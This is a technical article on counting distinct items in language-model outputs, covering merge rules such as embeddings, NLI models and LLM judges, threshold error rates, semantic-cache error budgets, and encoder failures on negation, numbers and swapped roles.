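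Loosening the radius from a similarity of 0.95 to 0.85 cuts NMI from 0.71 to 0.27, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index falls only from 0.86 to 0.79. The loosest setting probably merged nearly all the answers on many questions. If a rule puts all the answers to a question in one group, its pairwise agreement equals the share of pairs that truly belong together, and its Fowlkes–Mallows index is the square root of that share. The square root of 0.66 is 0.81, close to the 0.79 in the table. A rule that merged everything might therefore have scored about 0.8 on this index, so the better rules' scores of 0.84 to 0.87 are less impressive, and NMI separates the rules more clearly.

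The NLI model matches GPT-4o-mini on the two pair-based measures but has a lower NMI, possibly because it makes more mistakes with small groups, which contribute few pairs. McCabe and colleagues chose it for the rest of their experiments because it was cheaper and performed about as well. They compared the NLI model only without the question, so we don't know whether adding the question would have helped.

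Their scores for questions where the annotator put all the answers in one group are hard to interpret. Merging everything is correct for these questions, so a wider radius should raise the scores. But DBSCAN's NMI falls from 0.65 at a radius of 0.05 to 0.25 at 0.15, and its pairwise agreement rises from 0.77 to 0.80 before dropping to 0.76. The treatment of noise points could be part of the reason. Widening the radius can lower agreement if all noise points share one group, but it should almost never do so if each noise point forms its own group.

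But noise points can't explain the NLI model's scores on the same questions. When there is only one true group, no merge is false, so the Fowlkes–Mallows index for each question is the square root of its pairwise agreement. The NLI model averages 0.89 on both, which is possible only if it merged almost all of the items or almost none of them for nearly every question. These columns are therefore weak evidence for or against any of the rules.

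An equivalence judge does not require choosing a radius. Manchingal and colleagues used a judge that merges two answers only if all five versions of a model agree. They found that its groupings were stricter than those from a loose embedding threshold and looser than those from a tight one. However, a judge of intermediate strictness can still merge the wrong answers.

### Checking a judge by running programs

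Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (*Functional Entropy*, 2026) tested whether disagreement among generated programs predicts that a program is wrong. They gave 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL to five models from OpenAI and Google, and collected 11 programs per problem from each model. They grouped the programs with leader clustering, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether pairs of programs would produce the same outputs.

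To check the judge, they ran Python and SQL programs written by the most and least accurate models. They compared the Python programs' outputs on 444 problems, but for SQL they could compare only whether each query passed or failed.

| Programs written by | Language | Groups whose members all behaved alike | Equivalent programs split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Python | 96.1% | 10.3% |
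| GPT-4o-mini | Python | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SQL | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The third column measures false merges by *group purity*, the share of groups with at least two members in which every program gave the same result. The last column measures missed merges. Bouchard and colleagues took each set of Python programs with identical outputs, found the largest subset that the judge had put in one group, and counted the remaining programs as split off. For SQL, they treated all the passing queries for a problem as one such set.

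Running two programs can prove that they differ, but a finite number of tests can't prove that they are the same, because they might differ on an untested input. Some groups that look pure may therefore contain false merges, and some programs that look wrongly split off may really be different.

The SQL figures, including the 93.1% purity, are weaker evidence than the Python ones because two wrong queries count as behaving alike even if they return completely different data, and GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems. If every query independently had a 21% chance of passing, two queries chosen at random would have the same outcome 67% of the time (0.21² + 0.79²).

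The instructions to the judge also differed. The Python prompt allowed minor differences in how programs handle edge cases, while the SQL prompt required two queries to return the same results on any valid database. Two queries that pass on the test database could still fail that standard, so the judge may have been right to separate some of them.

The same share of programs split off can produce different distinct counts. If all 11 programs for a problem were equivalent, a rate of 10.3% would mean about one program split off and a distinct count of two. At 45.1%, about five programs would fall outside the largest group, and the count could be from two to six, depending on how those five were grouped.

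Bouchard and colleagues consider missed merges the safer mistake, because they make a model look less certain than it is. This is reasonable when the groups serve as a warning that code may be wrong. But when the goal is to count different solutions, missed merges could give a system credit for six solutions that all behave the same way.

### Entailment fails on code

Bouchard and colleagues also grouped the programs with an NLI model, the kind that did fairly well on POTATO. On more than 80% of Python and SQL problems, it put all the programs in a single group, whether or not they behaved alike.

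The grouping method affects AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Python, confidence scores based on the NLI groups had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53, except for one model at 0.74. Scores based on the language model's groups had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

The NLI model's probabilities still contained useful information. Its average probability that two programs do *not* contradict each other gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Converting the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts and then groups removed most of this signal. An evaluator who tries an NLI model on unfamiliar text should check the probabilities before concluding that the items are all the same, although a better threshold wouldn't necessarily fix the groups.

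Because leader clustering depends on the order of the items, Bouchard and colleagues reshuffled the programs ten times for samples of 100 problems. They report that the AUROC typically changed by 2 to 4 percentage points. For Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the AUROC of the score based on the number of groups ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. Gemini solved 91% of the Python problems, so a sample of 100 would contain only about nine failures, and changes to a few scores could move the AUROC considerably.

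They also reran a measure that doesn't depend on order, the share of the ten extra programs that the judge matched with the original one. Its AUROC still varied by 2 to 6 points, because the judge didn't always give the same verdict on the same pair. On SQL, it varied more than the AUROC of the measures based on groups. The judge's inconsistency may explain much of the variation after reshuffling. AUROC depends only on how programs rank against each other, so a fairly stable AUROC doesn't mean that the number of groups was stable.

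### Grouping by a model's own hidden states

An encoder reads each item separately, so it may miss what the item means in context. *Efficient Latent Semantic Clustering for Scaling Test-Time Computation of LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Latent Semantic Clustering, which instead uses vectors from the model that wrote the items. Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token. The method keeps the hidden state from one chosen layer at the last token of each item. The model has read the problem by then, so the vector can reflect the context.

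The method computes the cosine similarity of these vectors and applies spectral clustering. It sets the number of groups by counting how many eigenvalues of the normalised similarity graph fall below a threshold. If every similarity were 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues would equal the number of connected components. Real similarities lie in between, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold.

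Lee and colleagues tested the method on the first reasoning steps that Llama3-8B wrote for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A larger model, Llama3-70B, supplied the reference labels. The scores are averages over problems, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall shown.

| Merge rule | Context included | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
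| Bidirectional entailment, NLI model | no | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.130 |
| Bidirectional entailment, NLI model | yes | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.145 |
| Embeddings, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | no | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | yes | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| Embeddings, Mistral-7B | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 4.911 |
| Latent Semantic Clustering | already in the hidden states | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.007 |

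Without the context, the NLI model missed most equivalent steps. With it, the model found almost all of them but also made many false merges, probably because the shared text made the steps in every pair look alike. Bidirectional entailment often needs the question to compare short answers, but including it can cause over-merging when the context is long.

Latent Semantic Clustering had the best F1 (0.88) and was about 19 times as fast as the NLI model without context. It was also about three times as fast as the small encoder, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. However, the F1 score measures agreement with another language model, not with people. The two models, Llama3-70B and Llama3-8B, are from the same family, so similar training may have made their judgments more alike.

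The choice of vectors seems to have mattered more than most choices of grouping rule. With the same hidden states, DBSCAN and a method that repeatedly merges the closest groups both reached an F1 of 0.87, although Lee and colleagues tuned both methods' settings to maximize F1. Only k-means did much worse, at 0.74.

The method is less suitable for comparing systems than for making one system more efficient. It needs access to hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for their closed models. Grouping each system's items by its own hidden states would also give each system its own merge rule, so a difference in distinct counts could come from the vectors instead of the content.

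Lee and colleagues also used the groups to avoid exploring the same reasoning step twice. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, the search solved 85% of problems with the NLI model's groups, using about 83 model calls per problem, and 86% with the new method's groups, using about 81. The NLI version left out the context, so its groups had an F1 of only about 0.44 in the other test, half that of the new method. A system can evidently perform well with poor groups, so success on the final task isn't good evidence that a merge rule is accurate.

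### Why short answers may not predict results on longer items

The NLI models in these comparisons were different versions from the DeBERTa family. The newer version agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs in POTATO. The older one, used for both programs and reasoning steps, merged nearly all the programs but, without context, missed most equivalent reasoning steps. Because the same model made opposite mistakes on two kinds of text, its performance on one kind is weak evidence of which mistakes it will make on another. Embeddings nearly tied for the best result on POTATO, but that is also weak evidence of which mistakes they will make on other kinds of text.

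Answers such as "Asia" and "Africa" give an encoder little to represent besides the word that distinguishes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found, with another encoder, that different ideas answering the same prompt often have high similarity, so a radius that works for the names of continents could merge many different ideas.

Two answers to "Name a continent" usually either match or don't, but longer items can overlap in part. A person labelling them has to decide how much overlap makes two items equivalent, so the labels are less certain. That uncertainty also affects the 79% agreement between NoveltyBench's classifier and human labels on open-ended responses. This is less of a problem for programs, because they can be run and their outputs compared, but there is no equivalent test for ideas.

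How often a test's matches are correct also depends on the share of pairs that are equivalent. One model answering the same question 100 times repeats itself often. About two thirds of POTATO's pairs belong together if the loosest DBSCAN setting merged nearly everything, as its scores suggest. A list of claims or ideas may contain very few equivalent pairs. If a test accepts 95% of equivalent pairs and 5% of different ones, about 97% of its matches are correct when two thirds of pairs are equivalent. In a list of 20 claims with only one equivalent pair, the same test would accept about nine of the 189 different pairs, and only about 9% of its matches would be correct.

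## How the threshold sets the error rates and the count

Any pairwise test that produces a score needs a threshold, whether the score is a cosine similarity, an entailment probability or a judge's probability of "yes". If s is the score of a pair and τ is the threshold, the test makes its two kinds of error at these rates:

- **False-merge rate:** F(τ) = P(s ≥ τ, given that the items are distinct)
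- **Missed-merge rate:** M(τ) = P(s < τ, given that the items are equivalent)

Raising τ can only lower F and raise M. In practice, the scores of equivalent and distinct pairs overlap, so no threshold makes both rates zero. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) discusses this problem for semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar to an old one. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. Adding a condition to a question can easily cause this, because it changes the required answer but barely moves the question's embedding.

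Suppose the scores of distinct pairs follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and those of equivalent pairs follow one centred on 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A list of 200 items states 100 ideas once each and then restates each idea once. It has 19,900 pairs, of which 100 are equivalent, and the correct distinct count is 100. The last column of the table gives the expected count, assuming that the evaluator discards every item that matches any earlier item and that errors on different pairs are independent.

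| Threshold | False-merge rate | Missed-merge rate | Accuracy if half the pairs were equivalent | Share of accepted pairs that are equivalent | Distinct count (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 91% | 3% | 6 |
| 0.65 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93% | 7% | 15 |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 91% | 16% | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.62% | 30.9% | 84% | 36% | 87 |
| 0.80 | 0.13% | 50.0% | 75% | 65% | 135 |
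| 0.85 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 65% | 87% | 166 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 more than triples the count. At 0.76, the rule would wrongly discard about 20 new ideas and keep about 17 restatements. These errors nearly cancel, so the count of 97 would be close to correct.

### Why balanced test pairs mislead

Researchers often test a pairwise rule on a set where about half the pairs are equivalent. In the example, the best threshold for such a set is 0.65, which classifies 93% of pairs correctly. On the list of 200 items, the same threshold accepts about 1,320 non-equivalent pairs along with 93 equivalent ones, and the count falls to 15.

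Choosing the threshold by its accuracy on the list itself doesn't give the right count either. Only 100 of the 19,900 pairs are equivalent, so a test that called every pair different would be right 99.5% of the time. The threshold with the fewest wrong verdicts, about 0.83, gives a count of about 150. The thresholds that give the best balanced accuracy, the best accuracy on the list and the right count are therefore all different.

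*MeanCache* (2024) reports how a semantic cache performs at different thresholds. With the MPNet encoder and a threshold of 0.3, the cache's accuracy was 57%, and 54% of its matches were correct. If nearly every equivalent pair scored above 0.3, these figures imply that about half the test pairs were equivalent and that the cache wrongly matched nearly 90% of the distinct pairs. On the list of 200 items, fewer than 1% of matches would be correct at those error rates. The best threshold varied between encoders, and the 0.7 suggested by an earlier system, GPTCache, was suboptimal.

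The effect also appears in trained classifiers. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, note that 99.99% of the pairs in a realistic paraphrase task may be distinct. State-of-the-art models trained on QQP (question pairs from Quora) and WikiQA (a question-answering dataset) each had an average precision of only 2.4% when tested on data with a realistic imbalance. Average precision is the share of matches that are correct, averaged as the threshold falls to admit more of the equivalent pairs.

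### How pair errors become count errors

The effect of an error rate on the count depends on the grouping rule. The next table gives the expected counts for two lists, again assuming independent errors. One list has 200 distinct items and a false-merge rate of 1%, and the other has 20 rewordings of a single item and a missed-merge rate of 10%.

| List | Correct count | Connected components | No match with any earlier item | Leader clustering |
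|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 distinct items, 1% false merges | 200 | 34 | 87 | 110 |
| 20 rewordings of one item, 10% missed merges | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

In the list of 200 distinct items, each item could mistakenly match any of the 199 others. If each pair has a 1% chance of a false match, then on average about 27 items match nothing (200 × 0.99^199), about 159 join one large group, and the remaining 14 or so form five or six small groups.

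The discard rule's count comes from the same sum as for the 4,000 research ideas, which here is (1 − 0.99^200) / 0.01, or 86.6. Leader clustering compares each item only with the K existing leaders, so an item starts a new group with probability 0.99^K. The count is roughly ln(1 + 200 × 0.01) / 0.01, or 110.

When 90% of pairs are matched, connected components almost certainly form one group, because the rewordings have many chances to match correctly. The discard rule gives an average count of 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or 1.11. In leader clustering, there is only a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that all 19 later items match the first, so a second leader usually appears. After that, a new item misses both leaders only 1% of the time, and the average count is 1.96.

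A 1% false-merge rate therefore distorts the count much more here than a 10% missed-merge rate. One false match can remove an item from the count, while a repeat adds to it only if the test fails to match it to any of the earlier equivalents it is compared with. Lowering the false-merge rate to 0.1% would give a count of 180 to 182 under all three rules.

### What the independence assumption hides

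These calculations spread the errors evenly over the pairs, but real errors tend to cluster. A 1% false-merge rate among 200 items means 199 false matches. If 190 of them linked every pair in a set of 20 items on one subtopic, and the other nine didn't occur, the count would be 181 under all three rules. The overall loss would be much smaller than with independent errors, but the subtopic would lose 19 of its 20 items, so a system that found 20 related faults in a program would get credit for only one.

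Missed merges inflate the count more when they are clustered than when they are independent. Among 20 rewordings of one item, a 10% missed-merge rate means 19 missed pairs out of 190. If all 19 involve one odd wording that matches none of the others, even connected components gives a count of two. If 15 of the missed pairs instead cover every pairing among six wordings, and the list begins with those six, the discard rule and leader clustering both count six items.

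A writer trying to raise the score can look for rewordings that the test fails to match. Even if the test misses only 10% of ordinary rewordings, it could miss all the ones the writer keeps. If it matches no two of the 20 rewordings, every grouping rule counts 20 items. Results that assume independent errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a rule resists padding.

### Correcting for groups that the sample missed

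McCabe and colleagues use a formula to estimate how many meanings a model could produce, including those that a small sample misses. Under a simple statistical model in which some meanings are much more common than others, they expect ten answers to miss at least one meaning whenever more than four exist.

The formula starts from the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, 1 − f₁/n, where n is the number of items and f₁ is the number of groups with one member. They read coverage as the share of all groups that the sample contains. Dividing the number of observed groups k by this share gives

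kn / (n − f₁).

A high f₁ is evidence that many groups remain unseen. But a missed merge that splits one item off a larger group increases both k and f₁, so it raises the estimate in two ways.

Suppose ten items form groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The observed count is 4, and the estimate is 4 × 10 / 9, or 4.4. If the rule wrongly splits one item off each of the two largest groups, the sizes become 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The observed count rises to 6 and the estimate to 6 × 10 / 7, or 8.6. False merges also change the estimate more than the observed count. If the rule instead puts the single item into the group of four, both fall to 3.

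The Good–Turing formula is undefined when every group has one member, so in that case McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on the eigenvalues of a graph of entailment probabilities. Otherwise they take the larger of the two estimates. This doesn't protect against missed merges, which inflate the Good–Turing estimate, so that it will usually be the larger one.

Correcting semantic entropy with the combined estimate brought it closer to a reference value computed from 100 answers. For the model Phi-3.5 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.82 to 0.83. But the reference value also comes from grouped answers, so this comparison can't show how missed merges affect either the corrected entropy or the reference. An evaluator should settle the merge rule before correcting for unseen groups, and should also report the uncorrected count.

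### Setting the threshold from labelled pairs

The most direct way to set a threshold is to label pairs of items from the task and estimate F and M at several thresholds. The labels should follow the evaluator's own standard of sameness, and the labeled items should resemble those being counted in length and subject. A threshold of 0.8, which two well-known studies used for ideas, may not suit another encoder or kind of text.

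Randomly chosen pairs will contain too few equivalent ones. In the example with 100 repeated ideas, 500 random pairs would include only two or three. The evaluator can label more of the high-scoring pairs and then weight the results to match the whole list. Mussmann and colleagues collected training data in a similar way, using an embedding model to retrieve pairs whose classification was uncertain. This raised average precision from 2.4% on both datasets to 32.5% on QQP and 20.1% on WikiQA.

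Showing that a false-merge rate is low enough also takes many labels. If an evaluator checks 300 random pairs of distinct items and finds no false match, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. In the earlier case, a rate of 1% was enough to lose up to five sixths of the items. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no false match. For a single list, it is often easier to check every pair that the test accepted, plus a sample of the pairs just below the threshold.

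The labels used to check for false merges can be wrong. Manchingal and colleagues grouped candidate answers by embedding similarity and looked for groups that mixed answers matching the reference with answers that didn't. At a threshold of 0.5, questions averaged 1.46 groups, and 66% had a mixed group. At 0.8, they averaged 3.22 groups, and 31% had a mixed group. When the researchers used their own equivalence judge to group the answers, 38% of questions had a mixed group. But when they inspected 40 of those questions, they found that 31 had been flagged because a correct answer was marked as not matching the reference, such as "Five" for "5". Only seven were clear false merges, so an automatic audit would have greatly overstated how often the judge merged answers wrongly.

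Some researchers choose the threshold that works best for another task. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a method for detecting false answers about images, uses the threshold that maximises AUROC. That makes sense for a detector, but AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a threshold that halved every group count could do just as well.

### Costs that depend on who gains

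If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold should reflect it. Let a false merge cost c_F and a missed merge cost c_M. For a single pair, merging has the lower expected cost when the probability that the items are equivalent is at least

c_F / (c_F + c_M).

Manchingal and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for deciding whether a model should answer a question. If a wrong merge and a missed merge are equally bad, the evaluator merges two items when the probability that they are equivalent is at least ½. If a missed merge is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 9%. In the example with 100 repeated ideas, this would lower the best threshold from about 0.83 to 0.75.

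How much each kind of error matters depends on what the count is for. Padding is a bigger concern in a benchmark that developers train against than in a one-off study of existing text. Someone who screens medical answers with semantic entropy might prefer a missed merge to a false merge that hides real uncertainty.

However, the formula treats each pair separately, and many small risks of a false merge can add up to a large loss, as in the list of 200 distinct items. An evaluator who cares mainly about the count should label some complete lists and compare each threshold's counts with the correct ones. The evaluator should also check the groups, because errors that cancel out on one list may not cancel out on another.

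### Two thresholds with human review between them

A single threshold forces a decision on every pair, including those near the boundary. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) proposes a rule with three outcomes for two database records that may describe the same person: link them, keep them apart, or call them a "possible link" and leave the decision to a human reviewer.

The rule works by comparing features such as names and addresses. For each pattern of agreement γ, it calculates the ratio

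P(γ, given a match) / P(γ, given a non-match).

Pairs that score above an upper cut-off are links, and those below a lower cut-off are non-links. The evaluator sets the acceptable rates of false links and false non-links in advance, and these rates determine the cut-offs. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, at those error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. Lahiri and Law (2015), in *Record Linkage*, describe this as sending the fewest pairs to clerical review.

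The ratio also gives more weight to rare agreements. Two records that share an unusual surname are more likely to match than two that share a common one. Similarly, a shared mention of soap is little evidence that two ideas for cleaning clothes are repeats, but a shared unusual mechanism is much stronger evidence.

In the list of 100 repeated ideas, an evaluator could merge pairs that score at least 0.80, keep those below 0.70 separate and review the remaining pairs, which number about 460. If the reviewer judged them all correctly, the expected count would be 107, compared with 135 for a single threshold of 0.80. Lowering the bottom cut-off to 0.60 would reduce the missed-merge rate from 15.9% to 2.3%, but the reviewer would have to check almost 3,200 pairs. The expected count would then be 95, which is slightly too low because the reviewer would not see the few false matches that score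 0.80 or higher.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that a linkage process is of doubtful value if it leaves too many pairs for manual work. An evaluator can reduce that work by giving the middle band to a language model first, but the model's errors would then need a separate audit.

### A range of counts

If nobody can review the uncertain pairs, the evaluator can report a range for the count. Merging only surely equivalent pairs gives the high end, and merging all possibly equivalent pairs gives the low end. Manchingal and colleagues call a pair *surely* equivalent if all five versions of their model accept it, and *possibly* equivalent if at least one does.

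On test questions from CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B's answers formed an average of 2.98 groups under the sure standard and 1.41 under the possible one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 6.88 and 3.94. Part of each gap comes from the switch from leader clustering to connected components.

Using the same grouping rule at both ends of the range would isolate the uncertainty about equivalence. Connected components and the discard rule are suitable because adding a match can never raise their counts. With leader clustering, adding a match can raise the count. Suppose items A, B, C and D appear in that order, B has a similarity of 0.90 to both C and D, A and B have a similarity of 0.82, and every other pair has 0.70. At a threshold of 0.85, A and B are leaders and the other two join B, which makes two groups. At a looser threshold of 0.80, B joins A, so C and D have no leader to match and start their own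 groups, which makes three.

Even a range from a suitable rule shows only how much the five versions disagree. If all five share an error, both ends of the range will be wrong.

### Error guarantees from semantic caching

Research on semantic caches offers a way to limit false merges without one fixed threshold. Reusing a stored answer is like merging a new item into an existing group, and reusing a wrong one is like a false merge. The operator sets a limit, δ, on the share of questions that receive a wrong stored answer.

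*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes vCache, an earlier system that learns a separate rule for each stored answer. vCache fits a curve that relates similarity to the chance that reuse is correct, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the chance of error. If the allowed error rate, δ, is 1% and the estimated chance of error is 4%, vCache reuses the answer a quarter of the time, which keeps the overall risk at 1%. The rest of the time it calls the language model, and the new answer shows whether reuse would have been correct.

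Cui and colleagues tested vCache and other caches on five streams of questions, with three error budgets for each stream. GPTCache, with a fixed threshold of 0.99, stayed within the budget in 10 of the 15 cases and made up to 5.2 times the allowed errors in the others. vCache stayed within the budget in 14 cases, but on the three streams in random order it made only 12–55% of the allowed errors, partly because it never reused an answer with fewer than four labels of its own. Their own system, Surplus, which shares evidence between similar questions, stayed within the budget in all 15 cases.

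Calibrating once on early data was much less reliable. One method chose a threshold that met a 1% error budget on the first tenth of a stream, then kept it fixed. When the topics arrived in order instead of mixed together, its final error rate was 11.4 to 12.5 times the budget. An evaluator who sets a threshold on one generation of models and keeps it for later ones faces a similar risk, because training can change what the models write and how they word it.

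Surplus checks its errors by randomly auditing a share φ of the cases where it would otherwise reuse an answer. If reuse would have been wrong in A of those cases, it estimates the number of wrong answers served as A(1 − φ)/φ. For example, three errors in a 5% audit give an estimate of 57 wrong answers served. The estimate is correct on average whatever order the questions arrive in, but it is imprecise when the audit finds few errors, and in this example its standard error would be about 30.

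An evaluator can audit merges in the same way, and a limit on false merges per item is more useful than an error rate per pair. For 200 items, a 1% limit allows about two false merges, which would lower the count by two, whereas false matches in 1% of *pairs* would lower it by at least 90.

vCache's guarantee doesn't limit missed merges. A cache that never reuses an answer stays within any error budget and only costs more to run, but a merge rule that never merges counts every restatement as a separate item. The guarantee also assumes that vCache's curves have the right shape and that questions arrive independently from a stable source. A writer who adapts to the merge rule breaks the second assumption.

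The bound is also only as reliable as the labels. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that vCache limits disagreement with the language model, which may be wrong. In a re-implementation, 62–92% of reused answers were wrong when checked against the reference answers, because the model that had supplied them was usually wrong. Similarly, if an equivalence judge labels the pairs, the bound limits only disagreement with that judge, so the evaluator still has to compare the judge's labels with people's.

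### Reporting the count across thresholds

When Manchingal and colleagues grouped short answers by embedding similarity, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 more than doubled the number of groups. Because the count can change this much, an evaluator should report it at several thresholds, along with the grouping rule and the estimated error rates at each threshold. These thresholds should span the full range that the labelled pairs make plausible.

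Reporting the whole range also makes comparisons between systems easier to interpret. Suppose one system's count rises from 30 to 32 between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, while another's rises from 15 to 38. The first system leads at 0.70 and the second at 0.80. The second system must have many pairs that score between those thresholds, and they could be restatements or different ideas on a narrow topic. Until someone labels a sample of those pairs to find out, the counts don't support ranking one system above the other.

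## When distinct items are merged

The scores of distinct and equivalent pairs overlap partly because a small change in wording can reverse a claim. Adding "not" leaves every other word in place, while a restatement may change most of the words. A test that responds mainly to wording can therefore score a claim and its negation as more similar than a claim and its restatement.

### Negations, numbers and swapped roles

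Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Nine encoders gave the paraphrase similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase with eight encoders and tied with the ninth. With gte-base, the paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would merge the contradictory claims and leave the equivalent ones separate.

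Cao also negated sentences across a standard set of pairs that people had rated for similarity. Even among pairs rated at least 0.8 out of 1, the encoders on average placed the original sentence closer to its negation than to its partner about 23% of the time.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested other small changes in *Sentence Smith*. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one element and writes a new sentence from the altered graph. They ran 29 encoders on about 13,000 altered sentences, each paired with a true paraphrase of the original. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as the paraphrase did.

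| Change | Example | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "big snake" / "small snake" | 31% |
| Negation | "you need to" / "you don't need to" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | "the snake bites the tiger" / "the tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| Missing detail | "the snake bites the tiger" / "the snake bites" | 10% |
| More general word | "snake" / "animal" | 9% |

The last two rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary lists. The researchers kept only altered sentences that an NLI model labelled, with more than 90% confidence, as contradicting the original, but leaving out a detail usually makes a claim vaguer without contradicting it.

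The result also depends on how much the paraphrase changes the original wording. When the paraphrases kept most of the words, 20 of the 29 encoders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. With ChatGPT's freer paraphrases, only one scored above 0.8.

Encoders can also fail to capture numerical details. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On the main version of the test, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that Si and colleagues used for their research ideas, scored 50.6%. This evidence about merging is indirect, because the test requires knowing that 20% is "over 15%", which is harder than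 telling 20% from 5%.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares numbers with each other. In 19 of 24 models, similarity followed the written form of the numbers more closely than their value. Such a model could place 199 nearer to 109, which shares two of its digits, than to 200.

Opposing opinions can be merged in the same way. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports a test on 875 statements of opinion, each rewritten in two ways. One version reversed the opinion but kept the vocabulary, and the other changed only the vocabulary. Three encoders placed the reversed version closer to the original than the reworded version 70–95% of the time.

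### The same words in a different order

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with similar wording, only some of which are paraphrases. Their software swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as plausible. For example, one pair swaps the names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched." To get more true paraphrases, they also translated sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether each generated pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

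BERT, then a leading language model, scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora question pairs after training on such pairs, but only 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs were paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have scored about as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0% without lowering its score on ordinary pairs.

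Later results depend on whether the model reads the two sentences together. On PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) lists accuracies of 85–92% for models that do and 79% for LaBSE, which encodes each sentence separately. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, found a bigger gap after matching paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap, so that overlap couldn't distinguish them. Off-the-shelf encoders mostly had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the internal state of a language model that read both sentences together reached 0.90 to 0.96 for most recent models. This is a single-author preprint whose code isn't public yet, but the gap is in the same direction as in the earlier results.

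A model that reads both sentences together can still misjudge whether they are equivalent. Deng also asked models directly whether the sentences meant the same. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had an AUROC of about 0.61. An evaluator therefore has to test the specific model used as a judge, even if it is newer and stronger.

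Training on PAWS doesn't solve the problem in general either. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained a classifier on PAWS that had an error rate of only 15% on PAWS-X. But it accepted 47% of the pairs that people had rated as clearly not equivalent in another dataset, so a classifier can score well on PAWS and still severely over-merge ordinary sentences.

### Instructions that remove the difference

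Suppose a system reports that "the function crashes when the list is empty" and that "the function crashes when the list contains text". A judge told to compare core claims and ignore detail could reduce both to "the function crashes on bad input", although a programmer might need two separate fixes. The judge would be following its instructions, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem.

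A small change in a prompt's wording can affect which pairs a model accepts as equivalent. Michail, Clematide and Opitz asked Llama 3 8B whether sentences were "paraphrases" or, in another prompt, "semantically equivalent". It accepted 12.9% of the clearly non-equivalent pairs with the first wording and 2.4% with the second. But the stricter wording also raised the share of certain paraphrases that the model missed from 9.0% to 34.7%.

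In a list of 20 different items as closely related as those pairs, the first wording would produce about 25 false matches and the second about five. The researchers didn't test an instruction to ignore detail, but it would presumably make the judge even more lenient.

### Shared boilerplate

Two fault reports might share nine sentences that name the program, describe the test set-up and explain the severity rating. The tenth sentence is "The loop skips the last record" in one and "The function never closes the file" in the other. The two reports would have a similarity of 0.9 in the simplified model that adds up sentence vectors.

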